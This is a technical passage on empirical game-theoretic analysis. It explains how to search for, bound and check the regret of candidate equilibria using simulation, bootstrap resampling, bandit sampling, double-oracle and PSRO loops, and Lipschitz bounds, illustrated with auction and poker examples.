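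In the two-bidder auction with the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and exact payoffs, the search might start at (0.7, 0.7) and simulate a switch to 0.5, which gains 0.019. The new profile (0.5, 0.7) has a bound of zero, so the algorithm next simulates the other bidder's switch to 0.5, which gains 0.042. Now (0.5, 0.5) has the lowest bound. Its only untested deviation is 0.3, which earns 0.140 instead of 0.167, so the algorithm confirms the equilibrium after simulating four of the six distinct profiles.

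Wellman and colleagues write that minimum-regret-first search usually confirms a low-regret profile after exploring a small fraction of the game. The experiments by Jordan and colleagues support this only for games with helpful structure. In congestion games with 65,536 profiles, the search confirmed an equilibrium after exploring 0.15% of them. In five-player games with independent random payoffs, it needed on average 53% of the profiles with five strategies per player and 37% with ten, counting only games that had a pure equilibrium. Another method, which follows best replies and avoids profiles it has already visited, needed 52% and 42%, but minimum-regret-first search confirmed nearly stable profiles much sooner. Random payoffs are the hardest case because one profile's payoffs give no information about another's.

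With noisy payoffs, the simplest approach is to simulate each profile a fixed number of times and treat the averages as exact. Jordan and colleagues compared this approach, using 30 runs per profile, with an algorithm that keeps estimating each profile's chance of having the lowest regret and next simulates the profile that should change those estimates most. They tested both on a version of the supply chain game with 35 profiles. At realistic noise, the algorithm did better for most simulation budgets, and at nearly three times that noise, the two did about equally well.

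Lanier and colleagues compared minimum-regret-first search with their own method, which mixes simulated and predicted payoffs. When the strategy sets grew, the search ended with a regret of 0.091 of the payoff range in the smooth game and 0.222 in Colonel Blotto, while the mixed method ended with 0.024 and 0.082 at the same budget. When the strategy set was fixed, so that the model had no earlier rounds to learn from, the search did better than the mixed method at low budgets.

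The lower bound can be misleading, because a profile with no simulated deviations has a bound of zero. Lanier and colleagues derive a matching upper bound by filling every missing deviation payoff with the highest payoff possible in the game. In the earlier constructed game, strategy A earns 0.6 against everything and Z earns 1.0 against A. If only the payoff of Z against A is missing, the lower bound on the regret of (A, A) is zero and the upper bound is 0.4, which is the true regret. With noisy payoffs the upper bound also needs a margin for sampling error, and the analyst must have simulated the profiles that the candidate itself uses.

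Wellman and colleagues describe an algorithm by Fearnley and co-authors that limits regret to half the payoff range in any two-player game, using only 2|S| − 1 exact payoffs. The algorithm starts with any strategy for player 1, finds player 2's best reply, and then finds player 1's best reply to that. Player 1 mixes the original and new strategies equally, while player 2 keeps the best reply. The bound holds because each player is then playing a best reply at least half the time. In the auction with three fractions, starting from 0.7, the algorithm uses five of the nine ordered profiles and gives a regret of 0.021, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.067. Finding an exact equilibrium can require every profile.

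### Estimating regret by resampling

Most of these searches treat payoffs as exact, so a confirmed candidate may still owe its low regret to noise. Wiedenbeck and colleagues measure that uncertainty with the bootstrap, a statistical method that reuses the recorded runs to imitate the collection of new data:

1. Solve the estimated table and hold the candidate fixed.
2. For each profile, draw as many runs as it has from its own recorded runs, with replacement. Some runs come up several times and others not at all.
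3. Average the drawn runs to make a new payoff table.
4. Compute the candidate's regret in the new table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the regrets. The 95th percentile is the upper confidence bound.

The method assumes that the true game differs from the estimated table by about as much as the resampled tables do. The candidate has zero regret in the estimated table, so its regret in the resampled tables indicates how much regret it may have in the true game.

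Suppose that at the spurious equilibrium (0.7, 0.7), with 100 independent runs for each strategy, the table shows 0.5 earning 0.005 less than 0.7. The standard error of this difference is 0.0207, so switching to 0.5 looks profitable in about 40% of the resampled tables. The 95th percentile of the estimated gain is about 0.029, which is above the true regret of 0.019. With a single deviation, the textbook formula for a confidence interval gives the same answer. The bootstrap is useful when a candidate has many deviations or mixes several strategies, because there is no simple formula for the distribution of the largest of many related estimates.

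Wellman and colleagues apply the bootstrap to their small auction with 20 runs per profile. In the estimated equilibrium, players bid 0.3 with probability 0.35. Its true regret was 0.01, but Bennett's inequality only limited regret to 11.3. In the first resampled table, its regret was 0.14. Over 50 tables, the mean was 0.24, the median 0.16 and the 95th percentile 0.72. Even the mean was far too high compared with the true regret. The 95th percentile is also rough because it depends on the two or three highest of the 50 values.

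Cassell describes three ways to resample the data. The first resamples each player's payoffs separately, which ignores the correlation between payoffs in the same run. The second resamples whole runs of each profile, which preserves that correlation. The third draws one list of run numbers and uses it for every profile, which is faster but requires every profile to have the same number of runs. It suits runs that share random draws across profiles. In other cases it adds an artificial correlation between profiles, although Cassell reports that this did no harm in unpublished experiments.

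### How accurate the bootstrap is

Wiedenbeck and colleagues know of no proof that the bootstrap bound is valid for regret, so they tested it. They generated 1,000 games for each setting, added noise, solved the noisy tables and checked how often the true regret fell below the bootstrap bound. A good 95% bound should succeed 95% of the time. They also used a credit network game built from recorded simulations, with the full set of recordings standing in for the truth. Payoffs ranged from about 0 to 100, and the table shows the strongest noise level from their main tests:

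| Game | Runs per profile | Success, pure equilibria | Bound | Success, mixed equilibria | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs | 10 | 92.4% | 34.4 | 95.1% | 25.9 |
| Random payoffs | 100 | 94.7% | 1.5 | 95.5% | 6.3 |
| Congestion | 10 | 92.8% | 20.6 | 96.6% | 18.1 |
| Congestion | 100 | 97.2% | 0 | 94.1% | 1.8 |
| Credit network | 10 | 98.1% | 1.5 | 99.7% | 1.0 |
| Credit network | 100 | 97.1% | 0 | 92.7% | 0.2 |

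The results are close to 95% in the artificial games, including those with lopsided or two-peaked noise. But they are averages over many games, so they do not show that the bound is reliable for every game. The credit network results are less regular and improve less with more data. Wiedenbeck and colleagues suggest this may be because they had only one such game.

The bootstrap is too optimistic when there are very few runs, partly because resampled averages vary less than real ones. With m runs, their variance is (m − 1)/m times the true value, which is 20% too low with five runs and 1% too low with 100. Bounds also become unreliable when noise is much larger than the payoff differences.

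Checking the bound repeatedly and stopping when it looks good could make it optimistic too. Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested this with a rule that keeps simulating a candidate and its deviations until the whole confidence interval for regret lies above or below a tolerance. The rule classified at least 97% of candidates correctly in the artificial games and at least 92% in the credit network game. In one credit game test with a tolerance of 0.05, it wrongly rejected 12 of the 96 candidates that were within the tolerance and could not decide on the other 84 after 2,644 runs per profile. Regret is a maximum over deviations, and the upward bias in estimating a maximum makes wrong rejections more likely.

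They also compared a search that stops once some equilibrium has a bootstrap bound below 0.5 with two common rules of thumb. One stops when the table's equilibria no longer change between batches, and the other when every payoff has a standard error below 1:

| Stopping rule | Runs, noisy random games | Mean true regret | Runs, credit network | Mean true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria stop changing | 79 | 2.64 | 67 | 0.047 |
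| Small standard errors | 1,000 | 0.52 | 116 | 0.039 |
| Bootstrap bound | 94 | 0.93 | 11 | 0.030 |

The run counts are averages per profile, and 1,000 was the maximum allowed. The bootstrap rule used few runs, but in the noisy random games its mean regret exceeded its tolerance of 0.5, and the 95% bounds held only 90% of the time. The bounds also held only about 90% of the time in low-noise games where sampling stopped at the first check, after five runs. Wiedenbeck and colleagues recommend collecting more data when payoffs are very noisy.

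### Bounding regret as a bandit problem

The bootstrap needs runs of every profile that the candidate can produce. For a mixture of several strategies among many players, this can be thousands of profiles. The analyst can avoid listing them by drawing the other players' strategies at random from the mixture, giving one player strategy i, and recording that player's payoff. The average over many draws estimates the deviation payoff Dᵢ. If the mixture plays strategy j with probability pⱼ, the gain from switching to i is

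$$R_i=D_i-\sum_j p_j D_j$$

and the regret is the largest of these gains.

Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, treat the choice of which strategy to sample next as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Their algorithm produces an interval of a chosen width that contains the true regret with high probability. It doesn't need to identify the best deviation, because if two deviations gain 0.100 and 0.101, finding out which is better takes a very large number of runs, but either one gives nearly the same regret.

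For each deviation i, the algorithm computes the estimated gain and a margin of error,

$$B_i=\sqrt{2g^2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_k\frac{c_k^2}{T_k}}$$

Here T_k is the number of samples of strategy k, g limits how widely single payoffs vary, and δ is the risk of failure allowed for each margin. The weight c_k is 1 − pᵢ for the deviation i itself and p_k for every other strategy. At each step the algorithm:

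1. finds the deviation with the highest value of estimated gain plus margin;
2. samples the strategy that would shrink this deviation's margin most, which is the one with the largest c_k/T_k;
3. stops when the margin is at most half the chosen width.

Suppose the candidate equilibrium is to bid 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, and the most promising deviation is to bid 0.3. Bid 0.3 has weight 1, and bids 0.5 and 0.7 each have weight 0.5, so half the samples go to 0.3 and a quarter to each of the others. If 0.5 becomes the most promising deviation, its gain is half the difference between the payoffs of 0.5 and 0.7, and the algorithm stops sampling 0.3.

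Jecmen and colleagues tested the algorithm on three artificial problems with 20 strategies whose payoffs were 0 or 1. It consistently gave narrower intervals than the alternatives, which included sampling all strategies equally and an existing algorithm for identifying the best deviation. The researchers then bounded the regret of two published equilibria from a stock market simulator, with a target interval width of 0.1 at 95% confidence. The algorithm needed fewer samples than the simpler methods to reach this target.

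Payoffs in the stock market game had very large outliers, so Jecmen and colleagues took 10,000 preliminary samples and clipped all payoffs at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The interval therefore describes the regret of a game with clipped payoffs. Clipping can change which strategy is better. A strategy that earns 10 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise averages 1, more than a strategy that always earns 0.8. Clipping payoffs at 1 lowers the first strategy's average to 0.1, so the second looks better.

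### Checking a proposed equilibrium with new runs

The same final test can be used after direct estimation or regression. The analyst uses the payoff table or fitted function to find a candidate equilibrium, fixes it, and then simulates the candidate and its one-player deviations with new runs. The regret estimate uses only the new runs, so a poor model may lead to a poor candidate, but the model's errors cannot make that candidate pass. Gatchel and Wellman checked the equilibria of their learned auction models in this way.

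The check is also much cheaper than an accurate table. Take the two-bidder auction with 21 possible fractions and a candidate in which both bidders use the same one. Suppose the analyst wants every relevant payoff within 0.0095 of its true value, with 95% confidence, which puts the estimated regret within 0.019 of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality gives:

| | Distinct profiles | Payoffs that must be accurate | Runs per profile | Total runs |
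|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole table | 231 | 441 | 13,500 | 3.1 million |
| One pure candidate | 21 | 21 | 9,300 | 196,000 |

The check takes a sixteenth of the runs but covers only this one candidate. For a mixed candidate, the analyst can sample opponents from the mixture or use the bandit algorithm. If too many runs are required, a bootstrap of the new runs gives a tighter bound with a weaker guarantee. Taking the maximum of estimates biases the result upward, which makes this test stricter. A candidate that passes is therefore more trustworthy, and one that narrowly fails may deserve more runs.

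If the check refutes a candidate, the analyst can add the new runs to the table or the regression data and solve again. The next candidate then depends on those runs, so checking it requires another new set. Each attempt is also another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk below 5% however many attempts it takes, the analyst can allow a 2.5% risk for the first candidate, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous allowance for each later one.

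## Testing an equilibrium against the full game

A candidate equilibrium can pass every test against the strategies in the payoff table even though a player could gain by switching to a strategy that the analyst left out. More runs cannot reveal this, because they only make the payoff estimates already in the table more precise.

Suppose again that the two-bidder auction allows only the fractions 0.7 and 0.9. The fraction 0.7 earns more than 0.9 against either (0.078 to 0.033 against an opponent at 0.9), so (0.7, 0.7) is the only equilibrium of this restricted game. A hundred runs per profile are enough to show which fraction earns more, and more runs would not change the result. But in the full game a bidder can gain 0.019, almost a fifth of its payoff, by moving from 0.7 to 0.5.

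The same holds for any game. Write X for the restricted strategy sets, S for the full ones, and σ for a profile that uses only strategies in X. Then

$$\epsilon_X(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{r\in X_i}\bigl[u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\bigr]\;\le\;\max_i\max_{r\in S_i}\bigl[u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\bigr]=\epsilon_S(\sigma)$$

A profile's regret is the most any player can gain by unilaterally deviating from it. Adding strategies to the game adds possible deviations, so the regret of a fixed profile can only stay the same or rise. Wellman and colleagues call this property monotonicity in strategy sets. A profile's regret in the restricted game is therefore a lower bound on its regret in the full game.

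Regret can rise abruptly as strategies are added to the table. In the constructed game with 100 strategies, everyone playing A has zero regret against 98 of the 99 alternatives, so adding any of those leaves the regret unchanged. Adding Z raises it to 0.4.

### Adding best responses

The analyst can look for a profitable strategy missing from the table by computing a best response to the candidate, meaning a strategy that earns the most against it. If switching to the best response gains nothing, the candidate is an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the analyst adds the best response to the table, runs the new profiles and solves again.

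In the auction, the best response to 0.7 among all fractions is 0.5. Once 0.5 is in the table, it earns more than 0.7 and 0.9 do against each of the three fractions, so the equilibrium moves to (0.5, 0.5). The best response to 0.5 is 0.5 itself, so the loop stops after one addition, with zero regret over all fractions.

McMahan and co-authors proposed this loop in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games and called it the double oracle method. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response. With exact oracles and finitely many strategies, the loop always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, because each round either ends the loop or adds a new strategy. In the worst case, it adds nearly every strategy.

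With a continuous range of strategies, the loop may only approach the equilibrium. If the analyst starts the auction with the fraction 0.1 alone, each round adds a somewhat higher fraction, which then becomes the new equilibrium:

| Round | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Full-game regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.037 |
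| 3 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.001 |

The restricted regret is zero in every row. Analysts usually stop such a loop when the gain falls below a threshold or when they run out of time.

Regret falls from round to round here, but it can also rise. Wellman and colleagues give an example from Jordan and co-authors in which strategies 1, 2 and 3 always earn 1, 2 and 3, while strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against 2, 8 against 3 and 4 against itself. Adding the strategies in numerical order gives equilibria with full-game regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0. This is consistent with monotonicity, which applies to one fixed profile, because the equilibrium changes each round. A best-response loop that starts with strategy 1 would add strategy 4 next and then stop.

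PSRO, which Lanctot and co-authors introduced in 2017, runs this loop with reinforcement learning as the oracle, in which a program plays the game many times and adjusts its strategy towards whatever earns more. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes how each new strategy trains against opponents that draw a strategy from the current solution in every game. In a two-player game with k strategies per player, each round adds 2k + 1 new profiles.

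New strategies need not be trained against a Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and co-authors argued that a best response to the current equilibrium is too specialised, because it is trained to beat only the few strategies that the equilibrium uses. One of their alternatives gives every strategy at least a minimum probability in the training mixture. Jordan and co-authors found that even adding random strategies could speed up the search in a simple auction.

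### The equilibrium may not be the safest profile

If the full game's equilibrium lies outside the restricted sets, the restricted equilibrium may have more full-game regret than other profiles of the same strategies. An example comes from Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the opponent always earns the opposite amount:

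| Own strategy | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The loop starts with a, adds c, then adds b, and ends at (b, b), the equilibrium of the full game. When the set contains only a and c, the restricted equilibrium is for both players to choose c, and either could gain 2 by switching to b. If both mix a and c evenly, the most either can gain by switching is 1.5. If both play a about 41% of the time and c otherwise, that maximum gain falls to 1.22, the lowest possible with these two strategies.

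Jordan and co-authors call the profile with the lowest full-game regret the minimum-regret constrained profile. Its regret never rises as strategies are added, because every earlier profile remains available. Finding it usually takes a lot of computation, because the search must compute best responses to each profile it considers.

Wang and colleagues compared the restricted game's equilibrium with the minimum-regret profile in zero-sum games with 200 strategies per player and payoffs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. They restricted the games to small strategy sets and computed each profile's full-game regret, summed over the two players, for five games of each size. Averaging their figures for three strategies per player, I get a regret of 527 for the equilibrium and 317 for the minimum-regret profile. With thirteen strategies per player, the averages are 386 and 180.

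Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, simplified games with three and six cards, where best responses can be computed exactly. In Leduc poker, the profile from Lanctot and co-authors' alternative solver had clearly lower full-game regret than the equilibrium of the same table. An even mixture of all the strategies did badly, and its regret rose over much of the run as the double oracle loop added strategies. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the later strategies are good at exploiting weaknesses in the current equilibrium but poor at poker in general. Even if nobody should play such a strategy, it belongs in the table because it rules out exploitable equilibria.

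### What an unsuccessful search proves

The gain from any deviation the analyst tries is a lower bound on regret, because the best deviation gains at least as much. If a search finds a gain of 0.019, the candidate's regret is at least 0.019, apart from sampling error. If the search finds no gain, the lower bound is zero, which holds for every profile. Finding no gain is still evidence for the candidate, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find a gain if one existed.

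Every fraction between 0.3 and 0.7 earns more than 0.7 does against an opponent playing 0.7. Ten fractions drawn at random would all miss that range only 0.6% of the time. In the game with 100 strategies, only Z gains anything against A, and ten alternatives drawn at random would miss Z about 90% of the time. The analyst usually doesn't know which case applies.

For continuous strategies, *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games* (Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) uses simulated annealing. To avoid getting stuck at a local peak, this method proposes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on. The algorithm converges in the limit, but a finite search gives only a lower bound.

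Recent studies mostly train the best response by reinforcement learning. With the other players' strategies fixed, the problem has only one learner and is easier than finding an equilibrium, so *NashDreamer* (2026) gives the best-response learner 3,000 training steps, a tenth as many as the most heavily trained strategy it evaluates. It trains ten best responses from different random starts and reports the largest gain, which is the tightest lower bound these runs provide on the gain from deviating.

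*NashDreamer* also includes a test for a budget that is too small. A player can always keep the current strategy, so a true best response earns at least as much as the candidate does against itself. If the trained response earns less, the search fell short. No result in the study's main table failed this test, but passing it doesn't prove that the search was thorough, since a learner that only rediscovers the candidate's strategy would also pass.

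*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with very many agents, varies the learning method as well as the starting point. It trains one agent's best response in three ways, each with 50,000 simulated games, while all the other agents follow the candidate. Two use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and the third looks one step ahead using a learned estimate of future payoffs. The paper reports the best of the three results as "estimated exploitability" rather than the true regret. Three different methods are less likely to all miss the same deviation than three runs of one method. But each payoff is a noisy average over 1,000 games, so the result is a valid lower bound on regret only if the analyst measures the winning response again with new runs.

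Poker researchers often test a strategy against a fixed rule instead of a trained opponent. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses one called local best response, which calculates the exact probability of each hand the evaluated player might hold. It then considers four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything) and values each as though nobody would bet again. The paper's version only checks and calls in the first two betting rounds, which gives the evaluated player more chances to make mistakes. Because local best response is itself a legal strategy, its expected winnings are a valid lower bound on the evaluated player's exploitability. In the same study, some calculations of approximate exploitability took up to 12 hours, and some best responses took up to 24.

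A lower bound on exploitability can fall because the strategy improved or because its remaining weaknesses are harder to find. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent called Solly at Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits that all the players hold. Trained best responses won about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against much more advanced versions. Solly probably improved, but the best-response learner was a small neural network, and the remaining weaknesses may also have been harder for it to find. The paper notes that an optimal opponent might do better.

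When researchers can't compute exact best responses, they sometimes pool the strategies generated by all the competing methods and measure regret against that pool. This can rank the methods in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues tested the approach in a game where they could also compute the true regret. Some profiles with high full-game regret had quite low regret against the pool. Fictitious play, which trains each new strategy against an even mixture of the earlier ones, had lower regret than its competitors against the pool but higher regret in the full game. Wang and colleagues explain that one method's strategies may exploit another's but not vice versa, so the pool is a harder test for some profiles than for others.

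A related problem is that a candidate trained together with its challengers adapts to them, so a regret estimate that uses only those challengers will tend to be too low. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, train a strategy profile to minimise its estimated regret while ten challengers per player train to increase it. They found that if only the best challenger learned from each round, the others might never become useful, so they let every challenger learn and gave the better ones more weight. Their methods outperformed earlier ones on various continuous games. A new best response, trained after the profile is fixed, is still a fairer test of the final profile.

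### Upper bounds from exact best responses

An exact best response turns the lower bound into the regret itself. In the auction, a little algebra supplies one. An opponent at 0.7 is equally likely to bid anything between 0 and 0.7, so a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b/0.7 and expects to gain

$$\frac{(v-b)\,b}{0.7}$$

This is largest at b = v/2, so bidding half one's value is the best of all bidding rules, not just of the fixed fractions. The regret of (0.7, 0.7) is therefore still 0.019 when bidders may use any rule.

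In small card games, a computer can do the equivalent by working backwards through every possible continuation. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) calculates such values for a range of deliberately flawed opponents in Kuhn and Leduc poker, then reports each strategy's winnings as a fraction of the most that any strategy could win against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, that maximum is 2.375 per hand against a random player. An analyst could calibrate a best-response learner similarly, by checking what fraction of the true gain it finds in a small game before using it on a large one. This gives a rough idea of the learner's quality but no guarantee for the larger game.

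Exact best responses to single strategies also give an upper bound for mixed profiles. Wang and colleagues derive it by letting the deviating player respond separately to each pure profile that the others might play:

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma)\le\sum_{s_{-i}}\sigma(s_{-i})\max_{r}u_i(r,s_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)$$

The right-hand side is what a player could gain by knowing in advance how the others' randomisation will turn out. In the auction, 0.5 is the best response to both 0.5 and 0.7, so knowing the outcome of a mixture of the two gains the player nothing, and the bound is exact. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, tossing the coins fairly has zero regret, but the bound is 1. The bound also requires exact inner best responses, so it may be too low if a learner supplies them.

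### Upper bounds from a limit on how fast payoffs change

Without exact best responses, the analyst needs an assumption about the strategies that nobody has tried. Vorobeychik extended probabilistic bounds on equilibrium quality to games with infinitely many strategies by assuming Lipschitz continuity. This means that payoffs never change by more than a fixed amount L per unit of change in strategy. If the analyst tests a grid of strategies with step h, every strategy lies within h/2 of a tested one, so

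$$\epsilon_{\text{full}}(\sigma)\le\epsilon_{\text{grid}}(\sigma)+\frac{Lh}{2}$$

Against an opponent at 0.7, the payoff changes by at most about 0.48 per unit change in the fraction, for all fractions from 0 to 1. On a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, every fraction is within 0.05 of a grid point, so a deviation off the grid can gain at most 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024 more than the best one on it. The best deviation on the grid gains 0.019, so the regret of (0.7, 0.7) lies between 0.019 and 0.043. Halving the step would halve the width of this range but roughly double the number of fractions to simulate.

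Estimating L from the grid can give too low a value. Here the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points is 0.43, which is below the true maximum. Some games have no finite L, because the payoff jumps. If the opponent bids zero, a bidder who also bids zero wins half the time and earns 0.25 on average, while one who bids a tiny fraction more wins every time and earns almost 0.5.

The method also needs much more computation when strategies have several parameters. With five parameters and a step of 0.1 in each, the grid has 161,051 strategies. If L is 0.48 for each parameter, the five gaps together add 0.12. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, a grid is infeasible.

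Other bounds replace this assumption with a different one. *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti) gives guarantees for infinite strategy spaces that also depend on how regular the payoffs are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies programs that learn to play by copying recorded experts, and finds that no fixed level of copying error guarantees small regret in every game. Its upper bounds depend on how far best responses move when the other players' strategies change slightly, which varies by game.

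### How to read a reported epsilon

Suppose the analyst wants to certify (0.5, 0.5) using only a simulator and the assumption that L is at most 0.48. The analyst tests the seven fractions 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9 against an opponent at 0.5. A single run pays between 0 and 0.7, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 55,000 runs per fraction put all seven payoffs within 0.005 of the truth with 95% confidence. If 0.5 has the highest estimate, the bound on the regret has three parts:

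| Part | Size | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain on the grid | 0 | A better candidate |
| Sampling error in the two payoffs compared | 0.010 | More runs |
| Untested fractions between grid points | 0.024 | A finer grid |

The total is 0.034. With 95% confidence, a bidder who switches alone from 0.5 to another fixed fraction between 0.3 and 0.9 gains at most 0.034 on average, if values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and payoffs change no faster than assumed. The true regret is zero, but the data and the assumption are not enough to show that.

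Readers most easily overlook the range of deviations that the claim covers. A simple argument can sometimes extend that range without more testing. For example, a bidder who bids more than 0.9 of its value keeps less than a tenth of it, so it cannot earn the 0.167 that bidding 0.5 earns. In other cases, a wider range changes the answer. At (0.3, 0.3), the best fixed fraction gains 0.013, but the capped bidding rule that Reeves found to be the best reply gains 0.027. An epsilon also covers only one player switching alone, so it does not limit what two bidders could gain by cooperating. If the payoffs come from a player-reduced game, the tested deviation may be a whole group switching together.

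The 95% covers only the sampling error, not the chance that L is larger than assumed or that a trained best response missed a better one. If a bootstrap replaces Hoeffding's inequality, the percentage is only approximate. When a study reports regret against a trained opponent, that regret is a lower bound, so "0.02-Nash equilibrium" is too strong a description.

Studies also measure regret in different ways. Many report NashConv, which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) defines as the sum of all players' regrets. Researchers often use it to decide when to stop adding strategies. At (0.7, 0.7), NashConv is 0.038, twice the epsilon. With 100 players, it could be up to 100 times the epsilon.

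In games with private information, regret is usually averaged over everything a player might know. At (0.7, 0.7), a bidder with value v gains 0.057v² by bidding half its value. The average gain over all values is 0.019, but a bidder with a value of 1 gains three times as much. A player who decides whether to deviate after learning its value cares about its own gain, and a few types of player can gain a lot by deviating even when the average regret is small.

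Every part of the claim also depends on the simulator. If the simulator draws bidders' values from the wrong range, a finer grid or a stronger best response will not reveal the error.
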